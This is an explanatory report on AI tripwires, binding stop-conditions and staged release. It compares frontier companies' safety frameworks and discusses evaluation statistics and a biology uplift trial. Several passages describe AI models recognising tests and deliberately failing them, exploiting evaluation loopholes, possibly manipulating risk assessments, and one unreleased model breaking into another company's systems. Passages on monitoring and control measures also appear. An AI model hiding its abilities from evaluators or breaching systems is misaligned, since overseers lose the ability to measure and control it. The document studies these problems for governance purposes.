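# Tripwires and Binding Stop-Conditions for the Staged Release of Powerful AI

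## What tripwires, stop-conditions and staged release are

In AI governance, a tripwire is a capability, test result or event that a rule names in advance and that triggers a required response. For example, the rule might name the ability to guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon. A developer that found this ability in a new model would have to stop training the model, using it or offering it to customers until certain protections were in place. A stop-condition is the full rule around the tripwire, which sets out what must stop, who decides and what allows a restart. The best-known stop-conditions are promises AI companies have made about their own conduct. A stop-condition is binding only if the developer cannot waive or rewrite it on its own once it becomes burdensome.

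Staged release means widening access to a model in steps, with a set of checks before each step. It belongs with tripwires because a stop is most useful while the developer can still withdraw the model.

Stopping is expensive, especially when rivals carry on. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop these rules, wrote in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think-tank, that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

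### The seven parts of a stop-condition

Karnofsky's primer concerns if-then commitments: promises that if a model has a stated capability, then stated safeguards will be in place or work will stop. Its worked example is a model that could help a novice build a weapon of mass destruction. The example can be sorted into the seven parts that a complete stop-condition needs: a trigger, a test, a safety margin, the action required, a decider, a restart condition and any exceptions. (Karnofsky is married to the president of Anthropic, one of the companies that makes such promises, and has disclosed financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse.)

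The trigger is the ability to interactively advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Karnofsky's notes roughly define this person as someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, and a substantial chance as, for instance, more than 10 percent. He leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic. Companies call this kind of trigger a capability threshold, the level of ability at which their policy calls for stronger safeguards.

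*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) proposes criteria for choosing which AI abilities deserve a tripwire. The ability should have a plausible route to harm, with potential damage of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars. It should require protections that are hard to build, since developers should adopt easy ones now. It should also be testable and have some chance of arriving fairly soon. The paper offers six candidates: giving novices advice on weapons, helping state weapons programmes, making mass persuasion much cheaper, raising a middling state's cyber operations to the top tier, finding software vulnerabilities much faster, and automating AI research.

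The ideal test would give novices a laboratory and a chatbot and measure whether they produce a weapon more often than a control group, but nobody can run it. The Carnegie Endowment primer describes more practical substitutes. Volunteers can attempt laboratory tasks that are as hard as the real steps but involve a harmless pathogen. A human expert can play the part of a future model over a messaging app, which shows where advice helps most and yields material for automatic tests. The easiest option, and the usual practice in 2024, is to ask the model questions about biology and chemistry. A model that cannot answer them is unlikely to stand in for an expert, but a good score does not show that it can. Karnofsky therefore proposes "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could in principle run. He argues that once a model does well on those, the developer should treat the dangerous capability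 as a strong possibility and act on it.

Tests take time and models improve between them, so the stop needs a margin. It takes effect when the capability looks near, before it is clearly present. Karnofsky gives no figure for the margin and points to company policies. In the first of these, Anthropic (2023) promised to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (the computing power behind a model, adjusted for better training methods) and aimed for a sixfold buffer below the level of concern. Suppose the tests would trigger a stop at compute C and danger starts at 6C. A model just under C would be tested again just under 4C, before it reaches the danger level. This margin is reliable only if danger rises predictably with compute. Better prompting or new tools can make a finished model more capable with little or no further training, so Anthropic also promised to test every three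 months.

If the trigger is met, the developer in Karnofsky's example may offer the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined person's attempts to extract the dangerous advice. It may store the model only where terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and remove its training to refuse. A developer that cannot meet both conditions must not deploy or keep the model, which probably means pausing development when warning signs appear. Secure storage is part of containment, which is the security, access limits and isolation that keep outsiders from stealing or misusing a held-back model and keep the model from acting outside its permitted setting. Some rules call for less than a full stop. Pacing means deliberately slowing AI capabilities growth, without halting it, so that safety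 work can keep up. A waiting period is a fixed time during which a developer may not use a new model to make later models more capable.

The example gives little detail about who decides. Karnofsky writes for "a company or regulator", and when the commitment is voluntary, the company interprets its own test results. Two of the policies he surveyed sent results to the board of directors and announced outside audits. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had earlier gone further, suggesting a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access to a model, partly so that auditors need not fear losing their access after unflattering findings. A newer arrangement is the embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a developer. This access does not include the power to order a stop, which the rule would have to grant separately.

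Work can resume once the protections have passed testing. For deployment, Karnofsky suggests a red team of people who try to get the dangerous advice out of the model and certify the safeguards only if their attempts fail. For storage, he points to guidelines from RAND, a research institute, on how much security is needed against each kind of attacker. A restart condition can also require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

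A competitor clause is an exception that makes a developer's safeguards or pauses depend on what its rivals do. Karnofsky would allow one in early voluntary commitments, for cases where someone who ignores the commitments is close to building more capable models. The idea goes back to *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an outline by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. In METR's version, the developer must first exhaust other ways of preventing the risk, then tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own work is no longer safe. A related argument is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what other developers' models already impose. If a rival has released something just as dangerous, one more such model seems to add little. Anthropic ruled out this reasoning in 2023, to avoid a "race to the bottom".

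### The ladder of stages

Solaiman's *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) orders the ways of releasing a model, from fully closed to fully open. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that schemes like this leave the decisions to the developer. They also begin at release, but a stop-condition has to begin earlier.

| Stage | Who can use the model | What the developer can still undo |
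|---|---|---|
| Training | Testers only | Almost everything: it can pause, lock the weights away or delete them |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems | Access, but not work the model has already done |
| Limited access | Vetted outside testers or customers | Access, user by user |
| General release through the developer's own interface | Any customer | Access and features, at a growing cost to those who depend on them |
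| Open weights | Anyone with a copy | Practically nothing |

A model can be dangerous before it is released. Anthropic distinguished the risks of using a model from the risks of merely possessing one, chiefly theft. If a model overshot a threshold during training, staff were to lock down the weights immediately, and senior executives were to consider deleting them.

Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release. Rules that cover only what customers see do not apply to it. METR included internal deployment in 2023, saying that a developer that could not stop a model from helping with bioweapons would have to keep it from its own staff too. Revoking access at this stage ends further use, but it does not undo the code the model has written or the research it has sped up. This is a serious gap for a model that can automate AI research,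 since its successors may already have benefited from its work.

A developer keeps a good deal of control over a model after general release if the model runs on machines the developer controls. In *Deployment Corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) list five things the developer can do: block particular users, limit how often anyone may use the model, remove features, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. They expect developers to need these tools because some dangers appear only after release, when users find new ways to extend a model. In one of their scenarios, a company raises its hourly usage limit, customers build autonomous agents on the model, and some of the agents are used in a campaign to destabilise a small country. The company restores the limit but exempts emergency services and energy firms that have come to rely on the model, a dependence that makes any later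 stop harder.

Such restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for models with open weights, according to O'Brien and colleagues. A leak has the same effect as publishing the weights deliberately. In 2022 Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator Stable Diffusion by hosting the model itself, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

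### From Bostrom to Seoul, 2014 to 2024

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the word "tripwire" for a control method in which developers run covert tests on an AI system and switch it off if its behaviour, its abilities or the content of its processing passes a set limit. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 13*, which summarises the passage, cautions that control methods of this kind seem only to stall a powerful AI, which an unconstrained one may overtake as soon as someone else is less careful. Later tripwires have to restrain companies as well as machines, and the caution applies to them at least as much.

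OpenAI ran the best-known early trial of staged release. In February 2019, *Better language models and their implications* announced that OpenAI would withhold the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of malicious use and release a much smaller version instead. OpenAI released larger versions over the next nine months, ending with the full model. By then, researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. Other developers had already released larger models, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case. The delay allowed time for research. Judging by its final announcement, however, OpenAI had not set a tripwire, because it reported findings but named no result that would have cancelled the last step.

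Company scaling policies combined the two ideas in 2023. Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September and acknowledged help from METR, then called ARC Evals. METR published a general outline for such policies a week later. Anthropic sorted models into safety levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens, and attached stricter measures to each. It committed to pausing training whenever a model's abilities outpaced the measures in place, and to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause. OpenAI published its own framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind had one by mid-2024. METR presented such policies as a first step and expected them to be insufficient without regulation.

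At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Samsung, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, promised to publish frameworks with thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable. According to the UK government, they also committed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep risks below those thresholds. But each company was to set its own thresholds, with input from governments and others "as appropriate".

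### Four ways to fail

A stop-condition can fail because the developer does not detect that a model has crossed the threshold. Tests miss abilities that better prompting would bring out, and Anthropic conceded in 2023 that nobody could truly put an upper bound on what a model can do. It also anticipated models aware enough to hide their abilities in some tests.

Sometimes the warning comes and nobody invokes the stop-condition, and the rule itself can encourage this. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, one of Anthropic's own arguments for rewriting its policy was that the company had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would bring very costly measures or a pause.

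Reinterpretation is harder to spot, since the developer can claim to be following the rule. Phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", from OpenAI's first framework, can be read in many ways. Anthropic's first policy also left room for reinterpretation, because after a model triggered a test, the company could conclude that the test had been too cautious, write new ones, update the policy and carry on training. Sometimes that would be the right decision, but an outsider would have trouble telling whether the company had changed the test because it was too cautious or because it wanted to keep training.

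Finally, the developer can repeal the rule. Anthropic's board could amend the 2023 policy after consulting a trust set up to represent the public benefit. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment not to go ahead where that would be dangerous, a change that Karnofsky supported, according to the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. A developer that properly invokes a competitor clause is following the rule as written, so that is not one of these failures, even though the dangerous model still goes ahead.

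Several kinds of evidence bear on whether stop-conditions last, but none covers all four failures. Policy texts show who may make decisions, grant waivers and amend the policy, but not what those people will do under pressure. Experiments can measure how often tests miss a capability, and observing held-back models can show whether containment works and for how long. Formal models of races show when a competitor gains by keeping a promise to stop, given assumptions about payoffs and what rivals can see of each other. Forecasting models provide estimates of how much time a stop would gain. The conduct of companies and governments is the most direct evidence, though it covers only a few years. Nuclear power and aviation have decades of shutdowns and groundings to study, but most took place under regulators with legal powers, which a company's voluntary promise does not create.

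## Company policies: what the written rules require

Anthropic and OpenAI both name dangerous capabilities in advance but attach different consequences to them. OpenAI promises to halt development of a model that reaches its highest threshold. Anthropic had a comparable promise until February 2026 and now promises a delay only in certain competitive situations. At both companies, executives decide whether to go ahead.

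Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI works from version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, dated 15 April 2025. When it published a separate document on its new legal duties in May 2026, OpenAI (2026) called the framework the foundation of its approach, but three months later it announced a rewrite of the framework.

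### OpenAI: a halt at the highest threshold

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas of capability. Both concern severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process of making a biological threat without human help |
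| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running |

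OpenAI can keep training a model that reaches the High threshold as long as it secures the model properly, but it may not release the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The rules for internal use are looser. For cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For AI self-improvement, it lists only security controls at High, so its researchers could use such a model to help build the next one.

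OpenAI gives the same instruction for the Critical level in all three areas: "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs. The safeguards also seem to have to exist and work before development resumes, although this wording alone would require only a written standard. OpenAI separately requires a Critical model to have safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk during development, whether or not it plans a release.

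OpenAI gives no figure for "sufficiently". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 revision, objects that without a stated level of assurance the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This objection is stronger against the restart than against the halt, because an outsider can tell whether OpenAI has published a Critical standard but has no agreed measure of whether the safeguards are good enough.

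OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold in two steps. It first runs automated tests, for which it has already set the scores that would suggest a crossing. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses requests, gives it the best available tools, and treats the results as a lower bound on what users might later get the model to do. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, then reviews the results and can ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or having experts try to misuse the model. The group weighs all the evidence, so a high score alone does not trigger anything.

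OpenAI's policy sets no numerical safety margin. The company promises to begin work on safeguards when a model looks likely to cross a threshold, and it tests a model partway through development if it forecasts that the model could pose a severe risk before release. A halt in training therefore depends partly on a good forecast. If a model improves faster than the company expects, it could reach the Critical threshold before anyone tests for it.

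OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which the company's leadership can approve or reject. A committee of the board oversees these decisions. Leadership can therefore set aside a recommended safeguard without the consent of anyone outside the company.

In April 2025 OpenAI had no Critical model and expected to update the framework before it had one. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a then-unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework after Astra's results and a break-in by another unreleased model into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

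A new rule already requires OpenAI to monitor reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for every model at least as capable as one it calls Sol, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The monitoring samples every token, the small units of text a model processes, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. It adds about 20 percent to the computing required. In September OpenAI said it planned to release Astra soon, with tighter limits on access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. The 2025 framework contains no Critical standard that an outsider could use to check that plan.

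### Anthropic: company plans and industry-wide recommendations

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) barred the company from training or deploying a model capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The 2026 version separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks every leading developer should do. Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem in which, if one developer pauses and the others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace.

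| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Keep or improve its current filters, access controls, testing and security | A strong argument that use or theft of the model will not make catastrophe by individuals or small teams significantly more likely |
| Standing in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections at least as strong to more uses, and advise policymakers on the worst threats | A similar argument that also covers well-funded, well-staffed groups |
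| Sabotage by widely trusted AI systems with access to sensitive assets | Report on the systems' abilities, tendencies and monitoring | A strong argument that the systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much likelier |
| Automating or dramatically speeding up research, including AI research | Ambitious security projects, central logs of critical AI development, alignment tests and published reports with outside review | A strong argument that covers attackers backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the models themselves |

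The recommendations in effect call for a safety case at each threshold. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its own plans consist of protections, research and disclosure, and do not require the company to stop when a model crosses a threshold. It expects to meet the industry recommendation for known weapons and for sabotage, but does not guarantee that it will.

The two columns differ most on automated research, where the recommended controls would have to prevent even the chief executive from bypassing the company's internal usage rules. Anthropic plans to log critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. This monitoring could detect a breach, but requiring it is weaker than requiring a strong argument that no insider could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic keeps its more detailed goals in a separate roadmap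 and describes them as public goals rather than "hard commitments".

Disclosure is the firmest part of the policy. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report every three to six months explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The report must cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than earlier ones, including any used for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic finds between reports that it is using such a model internally, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This duty begins after the model is in use, so it informs outsiders about internal deployment but does not restrict it.

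Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, make the "ultimate determination" on each Risk Report and on any plans that depend on it. They then inform the board and the company's public-benefit trust. The officer also settles questions about how to interpret the policy. The policy has no separate waiver procedure, and it has few fixed prohibitions that would need one. The board can amend the policy after consulting the trust, and Anthropic may publish the new version on the day it takes effect.

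Outside reviewers have a defined role but no veto. Anthropic must engage at least one when a Risk Report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version omits information a safety researcher would need. The trust approves the choice of reviewer and can request a review at other times. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. They see a nearly complete version of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. They can publicly disagree with the report's conclusions, but Anthropic can go ahead in the meantime.

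### The three scenarios in Appendix A

Anthropic's remaining promises to delay are in Appendix A of its policy and depend on competitors. The appendix describes three scenarios, and Anthropic promises a delay in two of them. Both promises apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that the company concludes has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. A model that crossed only the biological weapons thresholds would not trigger either promise.

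In the first scenario, Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will have one imminently, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. It may also resume if it no longer believes it has a significant lead, so a rival's progress can end the delay even if Anthropic's model is no safer.

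The second scenario applies when competitors have strong safety measures. Anthropic needs strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk. If even one of them cannot, the scenario does not apply. When it does apply, Anthropic must delay until, as far as it can judge, it reduces overall risk at least as much as those competitors do.

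The third, which Anthropic calls "general upleveling", applies when a competitor has introduced a significantly better version of a particular safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost. Anthropic will then make a significant effort to match it, but says it "will not necessarily delay" in the meantime.

Neither promise covers the most competitive case. If Anthropic and two rivals are about level and one of the rivals has weak safeguards, Anthropic has promised no delay, because it has no clear lead and not all its competitors are careful. It has also promised no delay if it cannot tell how close or how careful they are. Anthropic expects to lack enough information in many cases and says it will use its best judgment. Both promises thus depend on evidence about rivals that those rivals have commercial reasons to keep secret.

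Anthropic argues that stopping alone in this position might do harm, because a careful developer would lose influence and the ability to do safety research at the frontier. If that is right, an unconditional promise to stop would be a mistake. But the argument depends on how much good the developer does by continuing, and the developer is poorly placed to judge that impartially.

The appendix's threshold for automated research can be met either by models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or by a doubling in the pace of AI progress that automation plausibly helped to cause. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in an amended share prospectus on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models. A day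 earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not appear to have met the threshold.

As Zinner points out, the two statements can both be true because one concerns a single model and the other the company's research as a whole. The difference matters for Appendix A, where the promises to delay depend on a highly capable model. It is unclear whether a company-wide finding about pace is enough. Even if it is, Anthropic must establish where its competitors stand before either promise takes effect. In the filing, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

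Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause even when its policy does not require it, according to its record of changes. The company also chooses when to end such a pause. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

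### Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI

In 2025 three other large American developers had published rules that differed in which activities they would stop. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set "critical capability levels" for misuse and for automated AI research. When a model reached one, the company was to review a safety case before releasing the model. For automated research, the review also covered large-scale internal deployment. An internal governance body judged whether the safety case was adequate. Google DeepMind's rules covered internal use more directly than Anthropic's do now, though the review controlled deployment rather than training.

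Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 was closer to OpenAI's. Meta would stop developing a model at its critical risk level and withhold release of one at its high level, with senior managers making these decisions. Work could proceed once mitigations had lowered the risk enough.

xAI, now SpaceXAI, took another approach in its risk management framework of August 2025. Among its conditions for deployment was that a model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, such as those about biological weapons. Another was that it lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models state what they believe when under pressure to say otherwise. These figures are unusually precise, but the first measures how well the safeguards work and not what the model could do without them. A highly dangerous model that reliably refused would pass. That may be acceptable for a public chatbot,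 but it gives no protection if someone steals the weights and removes the refusals.

### Competitor clauses and marginal risk

OpenAI also has a competitor clause, which works differently from Appendix A. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer".

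The last condition keeps companies that adopt this clause from repeatedly undercutting each other's safeguards. Suppose companies A and B both adopt it, and their safeguards score 9 and 6 out of ten. A may lower its safeguards to just above 6, but B cannot then cite A as a reason to lower its own, because A's are still better. If a third company without the clause scores 2, however, both may drop to just above 2, provided they judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise. That requirement is easier to meet once an equally dangerous model is already available.

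When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group assesses safeguards in ordinary decisions, it also takes into account the baseline risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same threshold. OpenAI can therefore give some weight to marginal risk, the risk its model adds to that baseline, without the public acknowledgement that the competitor clause requires.

Anthropic rejected marginal-risk reasoning in 2023, but it may now weigh its own models against "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If it relies partly on this argument when the industry-wide risk is high, it must use its Risk Report to compare itself with competitors, explain how the comparison affected the decision, set out any benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If the argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the trust must both explicitly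 approve the report.

Anthropic requires the trust's approval as well as the board's, which is a stronger check on who decides than anything in OpenAI's clause. OpenAI's clause is stronger on substance because it sets a minimum level of protection relative to the rival, while Anthropic sets no such minimum for these decisions. Both companies require disclosure, so others can at least see that the reasoning has changed.

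Two other developers also took competitors into account, in different ways. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones. Meta made the comparison part of its threshold, so that a model reached the critical level only if it would uniquely enable one of the catastrophic scenarios Meta had listed. If a rival's model already made the scenario possible, Meta could conclude that its own model had not crossed the threshold, and readers would see no exception to the rule because it had not formally applied.

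### How the frameworks score

In December 2025, researchers at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria came from established practice in safety-critical industries and covered risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best existing practices of all twelve would have scored 52 percent. The researchers found that one of the most common gaps was a general failure to specify capability thresholds at which companies would pause development.

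The scores are low partly because the standard comes from industries that can quantify their risks after decades of accidents, while AI developers still struggle to measure theirs. The finding on pauses is harder to excuse, since a company can name the result that would make it stop without knowing the exact probability of disaster. The scores predate Anthropic's rewrite, which removed one of the more explicit commitments to pause.

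The International AI Safety Report 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts, counted twelve companies that had published or updated frameworks in 2025. It found that the frameworks varied in the risks they covered and how they set thresholds, and that most such risk management remained voluntary. This variation makes it unreliable to compare frameworks by their labels. For example, "critical" at OpenAI refers to a capability that stops development, while at Google DeepMind it referred to one that called for a review before deployment.

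### Whether companies follow the rules

A company's written policy shows what the company has promised, but not whether it keeps the promise. In 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under its original policy and found several lapses. It had completed one round of tests three days late, and some tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer it had promised. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk. It then lengthened the interval between tests and dropped the fixed buffer, explaining that the science was not mature enough to support a precise figure.

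Anthropic now commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year. The review covers only whether the company followed the main procedures and excludes "substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that the right people had approved a Risk Report even if their decision was bad. Employees can also report suspected violations anonymously, and the company promises to protect them from retaliation.

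Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because the company had underestimated its capabilities. A safeguard that applies only above a certain capability level is of little use if the company wrongly places the model below that level.

Even with access to internal data, outsiders may disagree with a company about whether a threshold has been reached. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of July 2026 were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the automated-research threshold. Anthropic did not announce this crossing until November. METR had seen a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other data, and Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from the review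 before METR published it.

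## Experiments: can a crossed tripwire be detected?

A stop-condition cannot work unless someone notices that a model has met it. Since nobody can safely test for the harm itself, developers test models on safer tasks and infer from the results whether they could cause the harm. The inference is fairly strong when a model fails easy tests, but much weaker once it passes them. By 2026 the leading models were passing many of them.

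### From a test score to a trigger

Testers first choose a proxy task, which Karnofsky recommends doing by working backwards from the limit eval, the hardest test. A good proxy is a task that a model must be able to do to pass the limit eval, so failing it is evidence that the model lacks the dangerous ability. Easy proxies become less useful as models improve, and Karnofsky expected in 2024 that they would eventually neither reassure testers nor clearly indicate danger.

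Testers then have to draw out the model's best performance, which researchers call elicitation. Anthropic left some basic techniques out of some early tests, including chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model works through a problem in steps before answering, and best-of-N, in which it makes many attempts and the tester keeps the best. Anthropic thought these gaps were unlikely to have hidden much ability. A score can also go out of date without a new training run. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power on each answer.

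The safety margin has to cover poor elicitation as well as progress before the next test. Suppose the danger begins when a model succeeds at a task half the time, and the developer sets its alert at 18 successes in 60 attempts, or 30 percent. A model that succeeds half the time will almost never score below 18. But if the testers' prompts bring out only half of its ability, the testers should expect about 15 successes, and the model will stay under the alert roughly three times in four. A lower alert level would catch it, but would also cause more false alarms and more pressure to explain them away.

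To use Anthropic's original sixfold buffer, testers had to predict from a model's current scores what a model with six times the effective compute could do. They could not do this confidently, so the company relied on past observations and rough estimates. It acknowledged that it might need quantitative predictions later.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the buffer, a number outsiders could have checked, with informal estimates of how further scaling and research would affect results. It also stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. This let its staff use the newest tests, which were changing too quickly for the board to approve beforehand.

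The same revision kept the test after every fourfold increase in effective compute but replaced the three-month limit with six months of accumulated improvements to finished models. The shorter interval had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well. That is a valid reason for the change, but a longer interval needs a wider margin, and Anthropic had just dropped its fixed margin.

### What a run of failures proves

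A model that fails every test of a hazardous task may still be able to succeed occasionally. Suppose it makes 60 independent attempts and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of 60 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^60. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/60), or about 4.9 percent. The testers can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 5 percent, but not that it is zero. They would need 299 straight failures to lower the bound to 1 percent, and about 3,000 to lower it to 0.1 percent.

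How much a 5 percent success rate matters depends on how many attempts a user gets. Someone who can make 20 independent attempts and recognise a good answer would succeed at least once 64 percent of the time. Testers who allow the model only one attempt at each problem would miss this.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. If the 60 attempts consist of ten tries at each of six tasks, and a model that fails a task once always fails it, the testers have only six independent observations, and the upper bound is 39 percent. In either case, the bound applies only to the tested tasks, with the prompts and tools the testers used.

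### When models recognise tests

Repeating a test does not help if the model performs differently because it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues reported that models were increasingly distinguishing tests from real use and exploiting loopholes in evaluations. They concluded that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment.

Suppose a model can do a task 40 percent of the time but recognises 95 percent of the tests and fails all of those. Its measured success rate would be 2 percent, and it would fail all 60 attempts about three times in ten. Ten thousand attempts would give a very precise estimate of 2 percent, still far below the true rate of 40 percent. Loopholes can make the estimate too high instead, because a model that finds a shortcut to the right answer may score well without having the ability being tested.

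If a model recognises that it is being tested, this is a smaller problem for capability tests than for behaviour tests. Capability tests measure what a model can do, so the score is still valid if the model recognises the test but performs at its best. Behaviour tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it lies or evades monitoring, and good conduct during a recognised test is weak evidence about its conduct elsewhere. Bad results are more informative than good ones in both kinds of test, because a model that completes a dangerous task without a shortcut must be capable of it, and one that deceives its testers is known to deceive at least sometimes.

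Anthropic expects the problem to grow. It recommends very high standards of evidence for models that can automate AI research, because those models may be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and may be able to manipulate it. A developer using such models would have to question the software and analysis behind the test results as well as the results themselves.

### A trial with 153 novices

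Human trials avoid some of these problems by measuring what people achieve with a model's help. The largest such trial in a biology laboratory is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). It gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The five tasks used a safe substitute to simulate the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

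Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the trial measured how much the models could help rather than how well the safeguards worked. Participants received goals but no instructions, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

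The main measure was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed them. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing human cells, where 68.8 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the difference on this task was significant (79.7 percent compared with 62.5 percent).

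AI users also got further through the work and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 to 2.62. That range includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit.

The main result does not rule out that the models helped. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

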